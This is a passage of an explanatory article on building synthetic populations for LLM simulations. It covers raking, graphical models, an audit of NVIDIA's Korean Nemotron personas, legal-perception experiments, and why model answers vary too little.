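The first adjustment multiplies both male cells by 500/60 and both female cells by 500/40. This corrects the totals for men and women but gives 458 manual workers instead of 400, so the second adjustment multiplies the manual cells by 400/458 and the office cells by 600/542. The totals for men and women are then slightly off again, so the procedure repeats until both sets of totals fit.

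Raking preserves the strength of the survey's link between sex and type of work. The survey has two manual workers for every office worker among men and one for every three among women, so the odds of manual work are six times as high for men. In the final table, the odds are 300/200 for men and 100/400 for women, which is again a factor of six. Multiplying a whole row or column by one number can't change that factor.

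Raking therefore adds no information about how traits go together. Starting from a table with the same number in every cell, it would give 200 male manual workers, the same as independent draws. A combination missing from the survey stays missing, because raking can only multiply its count of zero. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) notes that the result depends on the survey as well as the fitting, and tests whether records written by a language model could replace the survey. The survey and the totals can also come from different years. *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) raked a 2019 survey to match 2011 census totals, so the links between traits are eight years newer than the totals.

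### Graphical models

A probabilistic graphical model combines many tables into one network of traits. An arrow from age to education means that the probability of each education level depends on age. Each trait has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the traits with arrows leading to it, and a computer creates a person by sampling the traits in the order of the arrows. The chain that Chang and colleagues used is a small example. If the modeller leaves out the arrow between two traits, they can be related only through other traits.

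The chip company NVIDIA uses this method for Nemotron-Personas, a collection of ten regional datasets with 410,000 downloads by August 2026. AI developers use it to generate training data and test users. In *NeMo Data Designer*, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) explain that the statistical model for the US set encodes "selected joint distributions" from Census Bureau tables, and a language model then writes each person's description. They report that a language model on its own failed to produce a realistic age distribution, let alone a realistic distribution of education by place and sex. They also warn that drawing traits from statistical distributions doesn't guarantee a match with a real population, partly because later quality filters may throw out unusual records.

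The modeller's choice of joint distributions therefore matters. In April 2026, NVIDIA released a set of one million personas of Korean adults aged 19 to 99, with more than 2,000 occupations. Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026), an article on a site where developers share models and data, calls every one of these personas "demographically accurate". But the documentation of an extended version, NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, states that sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's occupation independently, and that the model leaves out their combined effects. It attributes this to limited public data and the practical limits of the graphical model.

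This means, roughly, that being a woman shifts the chance of each occupation in the same way whether the person studied engineering or nursing. Occupation can still depend on sex.

### An audit of one million Korean personas

*Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) compared the Korean personas with official statistics. The dataset does well on single traits. The share of women is off by 0.06 percentage points, provincial shares are off by 0.06 points on average, and the age distribution is very close. Education is less accurate, with the share of people holding a bachelor's degree 7.1 points too high.

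To test the links between traits, Bae used Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two traits go together. It is 0 if knowing one trait says nothing about the other, and 1 if one trait completely determines the other. The calculation starts from the counts that we would expect if the traits were unrelated:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected, summed over all cells

V = √( χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1)) )

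Here n is the number of people and k is the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. In the town of machine operators and care workers, the expected count is 250 in every cell and each real count differs from it by 200. So χ² is 4 × 200² ÷ 250 = 640, and V is √(640 ÷ 1,000) = 0.8, compared with 0 for the independent draws.

Bae then divided the V of the personas by the V of the official figures and flagged any pair of traits with a ratio below 0.7, where the personas keep less than 70% of the real association. The 0.7 cutoff is a rule of thumb. A significance test would be of little use with a million records because it would flag even trivial differences.

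| Traits compared | V, personas | V, official | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 |
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 |
| Sex, age and being in the labour force | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 |
| Sex, birth year and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 |

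The personas' jobs are much less divided by sex than real Korean jobs. Women are 29% of the simulated machine operators but 10% of the real ones, and 40% of the simulated managers but 19% of the real ones. They are underrepresented in clerical work, at 41% of the personas compared with 53% in the official figures.

Field of study has even less influence on the personas' jobs. Among real education graduates, 83% work in professional occupations, compared with 40% of the personas with that degree. Among real engineering graduates, 18% operate plant or machinery, compared with 4% of the personas. Some difference is expected because the official figures come from a 2018 survey of recent graduates, while the personas can be any age. But when Bae kept only personas aged 23 to 26 with four-year degrees, the gap for engineers did not shrink.

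The personas' military service rates are the strangest result. South Korean men have to serve, and by Bae's estimate 26 to 29% of those aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. Among the personas, the share is between 1.1% and 1.7% at every age from 19 to 50, and it is higher at 31 to 35 than at 19 to 25. The comparison isn't exact, because the age groups differ and Bae derived the official figure from conscription numbers instead of a ready-made table. Still, if 26% of men aged 19 to 22 are serving, about 15% of all men aged 19 to 25 are, which is 13 times the simulated share. The nearly constant share among the personas looks like the share of career soldiers spread over all ages, but Bae doesn't settle on a cause, because NVIDIA has not published its sampling details.

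The pairs with ratios near 1 are useful as controls. First names come from Supreme Court records by sex and birth year, and the personas reproduce the rise and fall of names across generations. So the audit can detect a good match where one exists. Most of the failures occur where NVIDIA had said it was simplifying.

The personas can be wrong even when the ratio is near 1, because V measures the strength of an association but not its direction. If 90% of the women in the simulated town worked on machines and 90% of the men worked in care, V would still be 0.8 and the ratio would still be 1. The labour force ratio of 1.09 passes despite milder errors: the share of men under 30 in the labour force is 16 points too high among the personas, and the shares for men and women over 60 are about 13 points too low.

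#### How the result depends on occupation coding

The personas' occupations are free text with 2,120 different labels, which must be matched to the nine broad classes in the official table. Bae first used automatic rules, which classified 96% of the records and gave the ratio of 0.58 in the table. Bae then reviewed 757 labels by hand against the official Korean classification. For example, building guards moved from service work to elementary occupations, which alone affected almost 29,000 records. With the reviewed labels, the ratio rose to between 0.71 and 0.73, just above the threshold.

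This is a large change from an easily overlooked step. The automatic rules and three language models from different companies also disagreed, with all four choosing the same class for only 53% of the labels. Bae had also tested the rules by randomly changing up to 20% of the assignments, and the ratio stayed below 0.7 every time. That test offers limited reassurance because random errors weaken an association and so tend to lower the ratio, while systematic corrections, such as moving all the guards, can raise it.

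The conclusion about sex and occupation therefore depends on the coding, but the main finding doesn't. Women make up 29% of the simulated machine operators under either coding, three times the official share. Even at a ratio of 0.72, more than a quarter of the association is lost.

#### Other countries

Bae ran a similar comparison on NVIDIA's sets for six other countries. In the US set, the share of women among construction labourers is 46.5 points too high, or 12.5 times the official figure. These figures imply that women make up about half of the simulated construction labourers, compared with about 4% of the real ones. That is close to the 50/50 split expected if sex were drawn independently of occupation. Hugging Face's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) describes this dataset as "validated against U.S. Census distributions", but the validation may have covered only some distributions.

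The French and Brazilian sets had almost no occupations with a badly wrong share of women, but their occupation categories are much broader. Broad categories hide errors because they put men and women in different jobs into the same group. When Bae merged the Korean occupations into six groups, the number of flagged occupations fell from four of nine to two of six.

Bae advises against using the Korean personas to estimate occupation by sex or public attitudes, but considers them fine for trying out prompts and stress-testing software. Bae trained a simple statistical model on the personas to predict occupation from sex, age and education. Its predictions for other personas from the same dataset had a total variation distance of 0.001 from the occupations listed for them, compared with 0.159 for 816 employed people in a real Korean survey.

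### The same personas against different official figures

Official sources differ even on sex, age and province, where the Korean dataset does best. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, divided the million records into the 204 combinations of sex, age group and province and compared them with several official sources. The total variation distance from the population register for April 2026, the month of the dataset's release, was 0.0181, so the share of any group made up of these combinations differs from the register's by at most 1.81 percentage points. Against the 2024 census of Korean nationals, the limit was 0.56 points.

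Song and Hong express these limits as equivalent survey sizes. A random survey of about 2,900 people has a margin of error of 1.81 points, and one of about 30,000 has a margin of 0.56. The same dataset is therefore as accurate as a medium-sized survey or a very large one, depending on the official figures chosen.

They also calculated two values for judging whether a distance is small. If sex, age group and province were unrelated but each had the right totals, the distance would be 0.052. A million records drawn at random from the official distribution would differ from it by about 0.005 through chance alone. The personas' distance from the 2024 census is 0.0056, almost as small as that of a random draw. So the personas reproduce the real links among these three traits, but not the links with occupation.

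The official sources differ partly in whom they count. The register lists only Korean citizens, at their registered address, including those who live abroad. The census counts people where they usually live and can include or exclude foreign residents, of whom 1.9 million were adults in 2024. With all figures taken from autumn 2024, the personas' distance was 0.0056 from the census of nationals, 0.0083 from the register and 0.0142 from the census including foreign residents. The two versions of the census were 0.0131 apart, more than twice the personas' distance from the census of nationals.

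The other difference is the date. Song and Hong compared the personas with the register for 19 different months between April 2023 and April 2026, and the distance ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0222. It was smallest for January and February 2025. The personas stayed the same while the country got older. People of 70 and over are 15.2% of the adult personas, and their share of registered adults rose from 15.2% in January 2025 to 16.3% in April 2026. Out-of-date source tables explain the April 2026 gap better than a tendency of the model to underrepresent old people. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't identify the tables, and the Hugging Face article says only that they come from releases between 2020 and 2026.

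Raking removes most of this dependence on the date. When Song and Hong reweighted the personas to each month's official totals for sex, age and province, the distance stayed between 0.0067 and 0.0094. The spread between the best and worst months shrank to about a fifth of its previous size. The remaining distance came mostly from a difference in how the three traits combine, which raking to separate totals can't correct.

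Official joint counts exist for these three traits, so weighting can work even better. Each of the 204 groups can get a weight equal to its official share divided by its share among the personas, which reduces the distance to zero. In April 2026 these weights ranged from 0.87 to 1.24, so no persona counted for much more than another. But the correction requires at least one persona in every group. With single years of age instead of age groups, there are 2,754 combinations, and 25 of them had no personas.

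### What "census-aligned" can mean

Developers and researchers often call a persona set census-aligned, or something similar, after checking one trait at a time. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026), for example, reports "excellent" agreement on gender and "high" agreement on age for simulated Americans and Canadians. The paper states that these checks test whether the program works as designed, and they are reasonable for that purpose. But personas whose traits were drawn independently of one another would pass them too.

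The label means little until we know which traits match, whether they match jointly or only one by one, how fine the categories are, and which official figures served as the reference. The Korean set is aligned with the population of about the end of 2024 on sex, age group and province taken together, but not on occupation by sex or by field of study. Researchers could use it, after reweighting, to study regional attitudes, but they should not use it to study how women in factories see their working conditions, because it contains about three times too many of these women and most have the wrong background.

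The right reference depends on whom the personas are meant to represent. For an election poll it is the electorate, and Korean pollsters have to weight their samples to the register. For a study of hospital use it would be everyone living in the country, including foreigners. The source that the developer cites isn't always the right reference. For India, NVIDIA cites the 2011 census, but Bae flagged seven occupations when using that census as the reference, up from four with a 2023–24 labour survey.

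All of this concerns who the personas are. The error in a simulated total has a second part, which comes from what they do. Let p be the real share of people in a demographic group and q the simulated share, and let r be the fraction of the real group that does something, such as buying a product, and s the fraction of the simulated group. Then:

simulated total − real total = Σ (q − p) × r + Σ q × (s − r), summed over all groups

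Total variation distance limits the first sum. For the Korean personas and a yes-or-no question, that sum can't exceed 1.81 points if behaviour depends only on sex, age group and province, and weighting can bring it to zero. The second sum has no such limit. If the model makes every group ten points too likely to say yes, the total is ten points too high, no matter how well the demographics match.

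Song and Hong treat a demographic match as necessary but not sufficient for valid answers. In the crime study, Qwen's and Llama's populations had the same demographic make-up but very different assault rates.

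## Adding legal perceptions, attitudes and life stories

Even a population that matches the census exactly lacks most of what makes one person choose differently from another. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured how little demographics contribute in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study they have since revised and rerun with a newer model. They had a language model answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as each of 1,052 real adults. Given only a person's demographics, the model matched that person's answers 60.4% of the time. Giving everybody the sample's most common answer to each question would have scored 59.3%. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, which is roughly the best a simulation could do. Demographics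 therefore closed about one point of the 20-point gap between giving everybody the most common answer and that ceiling.

A simulation can get a total right even if it misjudges individuals. But when a profile leaves out a trait such as trust in the police, the model has to assume some level of trust, and it tends to assume much the same level for everyone. In a check on 200 participants, the model's answers from demographic profiles matched the real person's answers 61% of the time. They matched the answers it gave for a person it knew nothing about 75% of the time. Researchers also can't vary a trait that the profiles leave out. If the profiles don't include what punishment people expect for theft, a simulation can't estimate what people would do if they came to expect harsher sentences.

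Researchers can assume values for the missing traits, take them from a survey, derive them from published effect sizes, or let the language model make them up.

### The punishment ladder

Wang and colleagues assumed their personas' legal perceptions. In an experiment separate from their main crime runs, they gave the Qwen personas an impression of punishment at one of six levels.

| Level | Stealing the bag | Hitting the stranger |
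|---|---|---|
| 0 | No legal consequences | None, because bar fights are common |
| 1 | A warning or small fine | A warning, or removal by staff |
| 2 | A few months in jail and a fine | A fine or brief detention |
| 3 | One to two years in prison and significant fines | Assault charges and months or years in jail |
| 4 | Three to seven years in prison and a criminal record | Three to five years in prison and a criminal record |
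| 5 | More than seven years, large fines and social exclusion | More than five years and permanent status as a violent offender |

In Country A, crime rose sharply at level 0 and fell as the punishment became more severe. From level 3 upwards, no persona committed any of the three offences. If each run had 10,000 personas, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per 10,000. Qwen's theft rate without any punishment impression was 116 per 10,000, so adding that one sentence would have cut thefts by at least 97%. Crime also fell with severity in the other three countries.

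Wang and colleagues then asked which level came closest to the theft rate without a punishment impression. They write that this level tends to agree with Country A's actual law, under which a shoplifter may get a fine and probably won't be caught, and they take this as a sign that the model reflects real deterrence. The argument is weak, because one of the six levels has to be closest. The match with the law is also doubtful. Hermès bags usually cost thousands of dollars, and stealing one is a felony in almost every US state, with a possible sentence of more than a year. By law, that is level 3, where simulated theft is zero. A real thief can reasonably expect less punishment, mainly because police so rarely catch anyone, but none of the six levels represents that situation.

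The framework in *Law in Silico* lists both severity and the effectiveness of law enforcement as parts of a punishment impression. But the levels printed in the paper vary only severity, except for level 0, which removes the consequences altogether.

### What deters people

*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review of research on perceived risk, ranks the certainty of punishment as the most important component of deterrence, followed by its speed and then its severity. Doleac (2024) similarly concludes that policies that raise the chance that offenders are caught and face consequences deter more crime than longer or harsher punishment. Daniel Nagin's widely cited 2013 review had argued that the certainty of getting caught is the effective part. The ladder therefore varies severity, the component that matters least to people, yet Qwen responds to it as strongly as possible.

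There is a charitable reading. Someone who knew for sure that taking a bag would cost them two years in prison would almost certainly leave it in the shop, and the prompt doesn't say that the thief might get away with it. A standard economic model shows how much depends on this. In Nurhan and Short (2025), in *Modeling Crime Response to Deterrence*, people differ in how much they would gain from a crime, and they offend if the gain exceeds the expected punishment. The crime rate C is then

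C = ∫ Γ(γ) dγ, from κΔ to infinity

where γ is a person's gain, Γ is how gains are spread over the population, κ is the size of the punishment, and Δ is how much committing the crime raises the chance of a guilty verdict. Suppose that the average gain among would-be thieves is worth two weeks in prison to them, that gains follow an exponential distribution, and that stealing raises the chance of conviction by five percentage points. An 18-month sentence then has an expected cost of 78 × 0.05, or 3.9 weeks, and about 14% of them still steal. If conviction is certain, the cost is 78 weeks and practically nobody does. Qwen's zero fits the second case. Nurhan and Short assume that some people stand to gain more than any given punishment costs, so crime in their model never disappears completely.

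Their formula multiplies certainty by severity, so doubling either has the same effect, which the human evidence contradicts. The effects are also weaker than most people expect. According to Tyler, one study of drug laws found that differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variance in drug use, a correlation of about 0.22. If a quarter of people use drugs and half see the risk as high, that correlation means about 35% of those who see a low risk use drugs, compared with 15% of the rest. This is a real difference, but 15% is still far from zero. Some of the difference probably arises because people who use drugs without getting caught learn that the risk is low.

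Tyler also cites an estimate that a perceived risk below about 30% has little or no effect. US police clear only about 14% of reported property crimes, so much deterrence of theft depends on people overestimating the risk. The effect of overestimating can fade, as it did after a publicised crackdown on drunk driving. The crackdown reduced the offence at first, but drivers went back to their old habits once they realised the police were still unlikely to stop them.

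Comparing the two scenes tests the ladder more sharply than either scene does alone. In Tyler's review, deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as burglary, but not for crimes in the heat of the moment. The bar scene describes rapidly rising anger and a hand already on the bottle, so the threat of prison should reduce assault much less than theft. In the simulation, both fall to zero at the same level of the ladder. Simulated assault was already rare, at 25 per 10,000, so it could reach zero more easily. The comparison would be more informative with Llama, whose assault rate started at 1,199 per 10,000.

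### From one impression to a spread of beliefs

Every persona in a run received the same impression of punishment, but real people disagree about the law. A recent National Academies report describes perceptions of the chance of arrest as highly individual and dependent on experience, including past offending or arrest. Apel, in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, concludes that people know the legal punishments only roughly but notice changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour that concerns them. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) compared perceived with actual certainty, severity and speed of punishment, and found that people did not even rank them correctly.

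The theft rate depends on the spread of beliefs as well as their average. Suppose a simulated population steals at a rate of 600 per 10,000 if everyone is at level 0, 150 at level 1, 30 at level 2, and zero from level 3. If everyone is at level 2, the rate is 30. If people are evenly spread over levels 0 to 4, the average level is still 2, but the rate is (600 + 150 + 30 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 156. The people who expect no punishment commit most of the thefts, and those who expect four years in prison can't offset them because the rate is already zero at level 3.

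Who holds which belief also matters. In Qwen's runs for Country A, every thief was a drug user, and a quarter of the population used drugs. If all thieves are drug users at every level, everyone who expects no punishment is a drug user, and the remaining drug users are at level 1, the rate rises to 510, even though the share of people at each level is unchanged. Researchers therefore need the joint distribution of beliefs and traits like drug use and employment, just as they needed the joint distribution of the traits themselves.

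A survey could supply a persona's beliefs about the risk of arrest and the likely penalty. The US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, for example, asked young people for the percent chance that they would be arrested if they stole a car, and what penalty they would then expect. A researcher could pick a respondent with the same age, sex and history of drug use as the persona and copy both beliefs into the profile. Like sampling real records, this keeps any links among the respondents' answers. These answers come from young Americans and concern car theft, so a study of shoplifting would need its own questions.

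*On the Measurement of Subjective Apprehension Risk* (2022) found that laypeople use both numbers and words for probability somewhat inconsistently, that their numerical estimates are unlikely to be precise or durable, and that many seem to prefer words. The study suggests collecting both kinds of answer and trying anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of situations that every respondent rates, to show what each person means by a word like "likely". Verbal answers are also easy to put into a profile.

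If the profiles stated the chance of arrest and the penalty separately, the experiment could vary them independently. Three chances of arrest (5%, 30% and 90%) and three penalties (a fine, one year in prison and seven years) make nine conditions. If the simulated population behaves like the people in Tyler's review, theft should fall much more when the chance of arrest rises from 5% to 90% than when the penalty rises from a fine to seven years, and changes in the chance of arrest below 30% should have hardly any effect. Besides fear of punishment, the profiles in the crime study leave out whether people believe the police and courts are entitled to obedience, which Tyler reports predicts compliance better than fear of sanctions does.

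### Traits that the model invents

Surveys rarely ask every question a researcher needs, but a language model can complete any profile immediately. Li and colleagues tested how this affects the results. They had six open models add different amounts of detail to their 1,000 census-based personas per US state, which produced about a million personas in four tiers.

| Tier | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
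| Meta | Age, sex, race and state | Census tables |
| Objective tabular | Adds income, education, occupation and similar facts | The model, choosing from fixed categories |
| Subjective tabular | Adds politics, leisure preferences and similar traits | The model, writing its own entries in a template |
| Descriptive | A free-form description of a person with the given census traits | The model, with no template |

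The personas then voted in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the profiles and cast the votes, the meta personas came closest to the real results. The more the model had written in the profiles, the further left the vote moved, and with the most model-written profiles, every state voted Democratic in 2024. Donald Trump actually won 31 states that year, and Kamala Harris got about 26% of the vote in Wyoming, so the simulation was off by more than 20 points there. The vote also shifted left in the 2016 and 2020 simulations, although the models' training data presumably included the results.

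Li and colleagues also had each model vote on behalf of personas that the other models had written, and the pattern persisted, so it isn't specific to one model. The exception was Yi-34B, a Chinese chat model that leaned strongly to the right. The drift also appeared outside elections, when they asked the personas the first 500 questions of OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions with real Americans' answers, and 20 questions of their own on topics such as shopping and films. Personas with more model-written detail were more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheaper, less eco-friendly one, a liberal arts degree over a technical one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Nobody had asked real people those 20 questions, so the answers show which way the personas drifted but not how far they were from real opinion.

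The wording of the profiles suggests a reason. An automatic analysis found that the profiles became more positive and more subjective as the models wrote more. Words like "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and words for hardship were absent. A population described only in positive terms will give different answers from a real one.

The plainest personas did best because they contained no details invented by a model. When a model writes that a 50-year-old woman in Ohio is a Democrat, it applies its own estimate of how many such women are Democrats. The model that reads the profile then treats the invented party as a fact and votes accordingly, so any error in the estimate carries into the vote total. Fixed categories limit what the model can write, but it still determines how many people fall into each one. Prompts that asked for neutrality made no substantial difference.

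Although the meta personas did best, Li and colleagues conclude that no existing method, including theirs, reliably produces realistic opinions for a whole society. Some of the meta personas' accuracy may also come from the state name, since a model that has learned how Wyoming usually votes can predict its vote without a persona.

*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model given one trait can add others. The researchers gave five models the answers to 826 personality questionnaires, which GPT-4o had filled in, and asked for a person to match each one. GPT-4o made 99% of these people white and 0.1% conservative. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score on psychoticism, a scale that measures traits such as coldness and disregard for rules, GPT-4o made 89% of the people non-binary and 98% progressive. These figures have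 no real population to be compared with, but the shift is large enough to matter for legal perceptions. If a researcher writes that a persona doesn't care about the law and then asks a model to complete the profile, the model may fill in the rest from a stereotype.

### Traits from published studies

In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) decide which traits a persona needs by using the thousands of relationships that social scientists have measured between people's traits and their behaviour. They collected 11,638 studies of human subjects from leading journals in psychology, political science, economics, sociology, communication and multidisciplinary science. GPT-5.2 read each title and abstract and listed the variables, which ones influence which, in what direction, and how strongly. From a 2015 experiment on political misperceptions, for example, it extracted anger, anxiety, partisanship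 and exposure to corrections as influences on belief in misinformation.

Given a question, the system retrieves the 20 most relevant studies and merges their findings into a dependency graph. Arrows run from demographics to latent attributes, meaning traits such as reflective thinking that no census records, and from those to the outcome. The system keeps the three latent attributes with the most support in the studies. It then draws each persona's demographics from real microdata and its latent attributes from a Gaussian copula, a method for generating values that are correlated even though each follows its own distribution:

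u ~ N(0, Σ), z = F⁻¹(Φ(u))

The computer draws one number u per attribute from bell curves with the correlations in Σ. Φ turns each number into a percentile, and F⁻¹ looks up the value at that percentile in the attribute's own distribution. Suppose reflective thinking and media literacy have a correlation of 0.4, and a persona's draw for reflective thinking is 1.0. That is the 84th percentile, which might be a score of 6 out of 7. The persona's draw for media literacy will then vary randomly around 0.4, the 66th percentile. These steps need no language model, so generating a whole population costs less than 50 cents.

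Ye and colleagues used three language models to test the personas against real respondents on three topics. The table compares personas with only demographics to personas that also had the literature-based attributes.

| | Telling real headlines from fake: average error (0–1 scale) | Government should reduce income differences: average error (1–5 scale) | Attitude to AI tools: agreement beyond chance |
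|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.257 → 0.216 | 0.812 → 0.832 | 0.059 → 0.320 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.192 → 0.171 | 0.884 → 0.863 | 0.052 → 0.308 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.235 → 0.192 | 1.146 → 0.972 | 0.085 → 0.402 |

The gains on headlines and AI tools are consistent across models. On income differences, the method did worse than plain demographics with GPT-5.2 and only slightly better with Claude Haiku 4.5. Ye and colleagues suggest that the method helps most when an outcome depends on something that demographics don't capture. Education, for example, has a correlation of only 0.04 with support for redistribution in the real data, and every method exaggerated the link.

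The personas' extra attributes come from their demographics and the graph, so they contain no new information about the individual respondents. The improvement must come from helping the model interpret the demographics, so it depends on the quality of the graph. The evidence for the graph is weaker than one would expect from 11,638 studies, because most abstracts report only the direction of an effect, and GPT-5.2 supplied the strength for those. It also supplied the shape of each attribute's distribution. Human evaluators check a sample against the full papers, but much of the method still relies on GPT-5.2's estimates.

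Effect sizes for legal perceptions exist, but the collection probably contains only the deterrence research published in economics, sociology and general science journals, because criminology isn't one of the six fields. A copula with a correlation of about −0.22 between perceived risk and drug use would at least reproduce the modest link that Tyler describes.

### Interviews with real people

Park and colleagues asked people about themselves instead of inventing traits for them. An AI voice interviewer talked with each of the 1,052 participants for about two hours about their life story, work, family, politics and experiences with arrest. The model, Claude Opus 5.5, then read the transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and answered the survey questions as that person. Other versions received the person's survey answers (without the questions under test), a short self-description or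 only demographics.

| What the model knew about the person | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| A short paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

The study's first version became known for its interview agents' score of 85%, compared with about 70% for agents given only demographics, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) recounts. On this scale, 100% means matching people as well as they match themselves two weeks later. The new results are roughly 87% for interviews and 76% for demographics, but giving everyone the most common answer already scores about 75%, so most of the original 85% could be reached without knowing anything about the individuals.

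The paragraph that people wrote about themselves didn't help at all, although it was true. Accuracy seems to depend on the amount of relevant content. The interviews contained an explicit answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a person who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. With 80% of the transcript removed at random, accuracy was still 67.1%, and a bullet-point summary scored 68.7%. The method therefore needs less interview material than it appears to, and the survey answers alone did as well as the interviews.

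*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) uses the same idea for attitudes to retirement. Its agents receive the same seven demographic variables as the comparison agents, plus a real person's answers to about 175 questions from the European survey SHARE.

Richer profiles also made the simulated sample more realistic as a group. Demographic profiles exaggerated how closely people's attitudes follow their ideology, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the real participants. Interviews and survey answers reduced the correlation to 0.38. In five published experiments, demographic agents overstated the effect of the treatment by a median factor of 8.2, and the richest agents still overstated it by a factor of 4.9. The punishment ladder is a similar experiment, in which the same people respond to one changed sentence, so an exaggerated response there is to be expected.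 Five experiments are too few to show how large the exaggeration usually is. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, the company that sells simulated customers, but they designed the study and collected the data before that.

Each of these agents copies a real person who was interviewed, but a census-based persona has no real counterpart to interview. A researcher could give each persona the transcript of a similar participant, but the 1,052 participants include too few people from some groups. Only 2.3% had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%, so about 24 interviews would have to represent a tenth of the adult population. Unemployed drug users committed most of the thefts in Country A and were 1% of the personas, which would be about ten people in a sample of this size.

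The interviews didn't improve every kind of answer. Participants also played five economic games for real money, with decisions such as how much to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 when given demographics and 0.29 when given the interview and survey answers combined. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The model's choices were closer to the money-maximising option than the participants' were, however much information it had about them.

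## How a model turns profiles into choices, and why they vary too little

Richer profiles did not make the model's choices in the economic games more accurate, so some of the error must arise later, when the model turns a finished profile into a choice.

### From a prompt to a share

*Answering the persona, not the person* includes an example prompt in which the model must act as a 47-year-old woman in a small Polish town who has a paid job, 14 years of education and good health. The profile also lists how much 21 personal values matter to her, such as following rules or caring for nature. The model must choose exactly one of five answers to the question of how worried she is about climate change.

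The model gives a score to every word fragment that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T), summed over all fragments j

Here zᵢ is the score of fragment i, and T is the temperature. If "yes" scores 2.94 more than "no" and every other fragment has a negligible probability, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 95% and 5%. The program then draws a random number to choose an answer according to these probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the top-scoring answer more, and at 0 the model always gives it.

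The program repeats this for every persona, and the share of "yes" answers becomes the simulated figure for the population. Some researchers ask each persona several times to reduce random error. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of cultural tastes, generated 60 answers for each of 9,249 real survey respondents. Researchers can also skip the draw and read the probabilities directly. Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024) did this without personas in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*. They asked a model for a candidate's vote share in a state as a whole number, and used the probabilities it assigned to the numbers from 0 to 100 as the forecast.

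This procedure can preserve the variety in real people's choices. If 60% of real people with a certain profile would say yes, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% for that profile, the pooled share of yes answers will be about 60%. But most current models give much more lopsided probabilities.

### How 60/40 becomes 95/5

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 drivers in a region want a higher speed limit. Among them are 50 ambulance drivers, most of whom are against it. A model that gives every persona the most typical answer for its profile produces this result:

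| | Personas | Real people in favour | Typical answer | Personas in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance drivers | 50 | 11 (22%) | No | 0 |
| Other drivers | 950 | 589 (62%) | Yes | 950 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | | 950 (95%) |

Each of these answers is a sensible guess. If the personas were copies of real drivers, the typical answer would be right for 628 of them (589 in favour and 39 ambulance drivers against). Drawing each answer at random with the correct probabilities would be right for only about 535. The typical answer is therefore the best guess for each person, but using it for everyone gives a poor estimate of how many people hold each view.

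After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to give answers that people rate highly, which favours the best answer over a random draw from the range of human answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites several studies that fit this explanation. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that the extra training makes a model's output less diverse. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) found that, on more than half of the items in a public-opinion benchmark, models trained to follow instructions gave the same answer every time for the same persona. Grief-Albert and colleagues (2026) found that versions of models without the extra training came closer to the real distribution of answers in a Pew survey panel. GPT-3, which did well in Argyle and colleagues' early study, did not have this training either.

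Raising the temperature has little effect when the model gives one answer a very high probability. A probability of 95% at a temperature of 1 becomes 91% at 1.3 and 81% at 2, which is usually the highest setting that AI companies allow. Lowering it to 60% would take a temperature of about 7.3, where thousands of unrelated word fragments would also become likely. Özkan (2026) tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3 in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, and the spread ratio (the standard deviation of simulated answers divided by that of human answers) stayed at about 0.5.

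Even if a temperature gave the right total, the personas would not differ from one another as people do. A persona that says yes with a probability of 60% gives the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Park and colleagues' participants repeated about 80% of their survey answers after two weeks. Real drivers who want a higher speed limit will probably also dislike speed cameras, but random draws on the two questions are unrelated.

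### Asking each persona or asking once

Özkan compared two ways of getting a population's answers from the same model. He based the profiles on 2,414 real respondents to the Turkish part of the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Each profile combined a respondent's demographics and answers about values with a short first-person description. The profiles were diverse, and 77% had a unique combination of values.

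With the separate approach, 40 of these personas each chose one option in a scenario, and Özkan pooled the choices. With the single-request approach, he asked the model directly how the population's answers would be distributed, and averaged three replies. He ran four scenarios five times each.

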